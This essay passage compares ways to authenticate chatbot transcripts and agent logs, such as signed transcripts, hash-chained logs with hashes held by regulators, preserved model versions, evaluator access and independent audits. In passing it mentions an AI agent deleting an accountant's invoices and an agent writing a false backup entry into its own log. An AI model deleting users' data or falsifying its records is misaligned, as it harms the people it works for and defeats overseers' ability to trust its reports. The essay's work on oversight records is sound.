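Transcripts and logs need different protection, because the organisation best able to authenticate them is often the one they embarrass. The table lists the main options. Nobody seems to have tested whether any of them changes what evaluators or the public believe, so the case for them rests on reasoning about how they work.

| Measure | Question it could help to settle | Who must be trusted |
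|---|---|---|
| Conversation link hosted by the developer | Did the user invent the chatbot's answer? | The developer, to store and show the conversation unaltered |
| Signed transcript kept by the user | Did the developer's system produce this text? | The developer, to sign every answer and protect its key |
| Tamper-evident log with hashes held outside | Has anyone changed the record since? | Whoever recorded the events, and at least one outside holder of the hashes |
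| Preserved model version | Can this model behave this way? | Whoever stores it, to supply the right version and settings |
| Outside evaluators with direct access | Is a reported test result real? | The evaluators, and the developer, to give them the system that customers use |
| Protected whistleblowing | Did the developer leave something out? | The employee, until someone checks the documents |
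| Independent audit | Do the developer's records and procedures hold up? | The auditor, and whoever chooses and pays the auditor |

If a user shares a conversation as a link to a page on the developer's site, the user can't forge it, but the developer could take the page down. An outside archive could save a copy as soon as the user shares the link, so that readers would rely on two organisations instead of the developer alone.

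A signed transcript would give the user more independence. The developer would sign each conversation as it took place and send the user the signature. Someone who later edited the page in a browser couldn't produce a matching signature, and the developer couldn't easily disown the text. The signature would have to cover the whole conversation, including any instructions from the user. Otherwise a user could ask for an alarming sentence and show only the reply.

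The accountant whose agent deleted her invoices needs a record of what the agent did as well as what it told her. In a tamper-evident log, each entry contains a hash of the entry before it. If someone alters entry 500, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 501, and anyone who checks the log will see that it was altered.

This doesn't stop a developer that holds the only copy, because it can alter entry 500 and recalculate every later hash. The new log would be consistent, so a log held only by the developer can't settle its dispute with the accountant. The developer would also have to send the latest hash to an outsider, such as a regulator, perhaps every hour. If it later changed an older entry, the recalculated hashes would no longer match the regulator's copy. A hash doesn't reveal the text behind it, so the developer could do this without handing over its customers' conversations.

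Even then, the log shows only that nobody changed its entries after they were written. If an agent can write to its own log, it could record a backup that it never made, and the hashes would protect the false entry. A separate program that the agent can't control should therefore write the log.

Preserving each version of a model would let people fairly test screenshots of its answers. They couldn't do this with Google's AI Overviews because Google was already changing the answers. The developer would also need to keep the model's hidden instructions, tools and settings. It could publish a hash of the model's files on release, so that investigators could later confirm they had the same version. If a reported failure was rare, failing to reproduce it would still be weak evidence against the report.

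Evaluators with direct access can make their own recordings, so they don't have to accept the developer's account of a test. They are less useful for checking a past incident in one customer's files unless they can also search the logs. They also need to be free to publish, because a result that the developer can suppress won't help outsiders judge whether a denial is true.

None of these records helps much if the developer never logged the failure or never reported it. An employee may know about the failure, and legal protection makes it less risky to speak up. But leaked documents are mostly text, which is easy to forge and to deny. If the leak includes log entries, a regulator that holds the hashes could check whether the entries are original without relying on the employee or the developer. However, the files might contain details that identify the employee, much as a camera's signature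 can identify a witness.

A law signed in July 2026 makes Illinois the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors with access to logs could compare them with copies that users had saved. Random checks would find widespread tampering but could easily miss a single case. If a developer had altered one conversation in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 would have about a 10% chance of including an altered one, and the auditor would need to sample about 30,000 for a 95% chance.

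Auditors would be more useful to someone like the accountant if they also looked up disputed conversations on request. An annual audit might reach her case months after she reported it, so the developer would have to keep the relevant logs until then.
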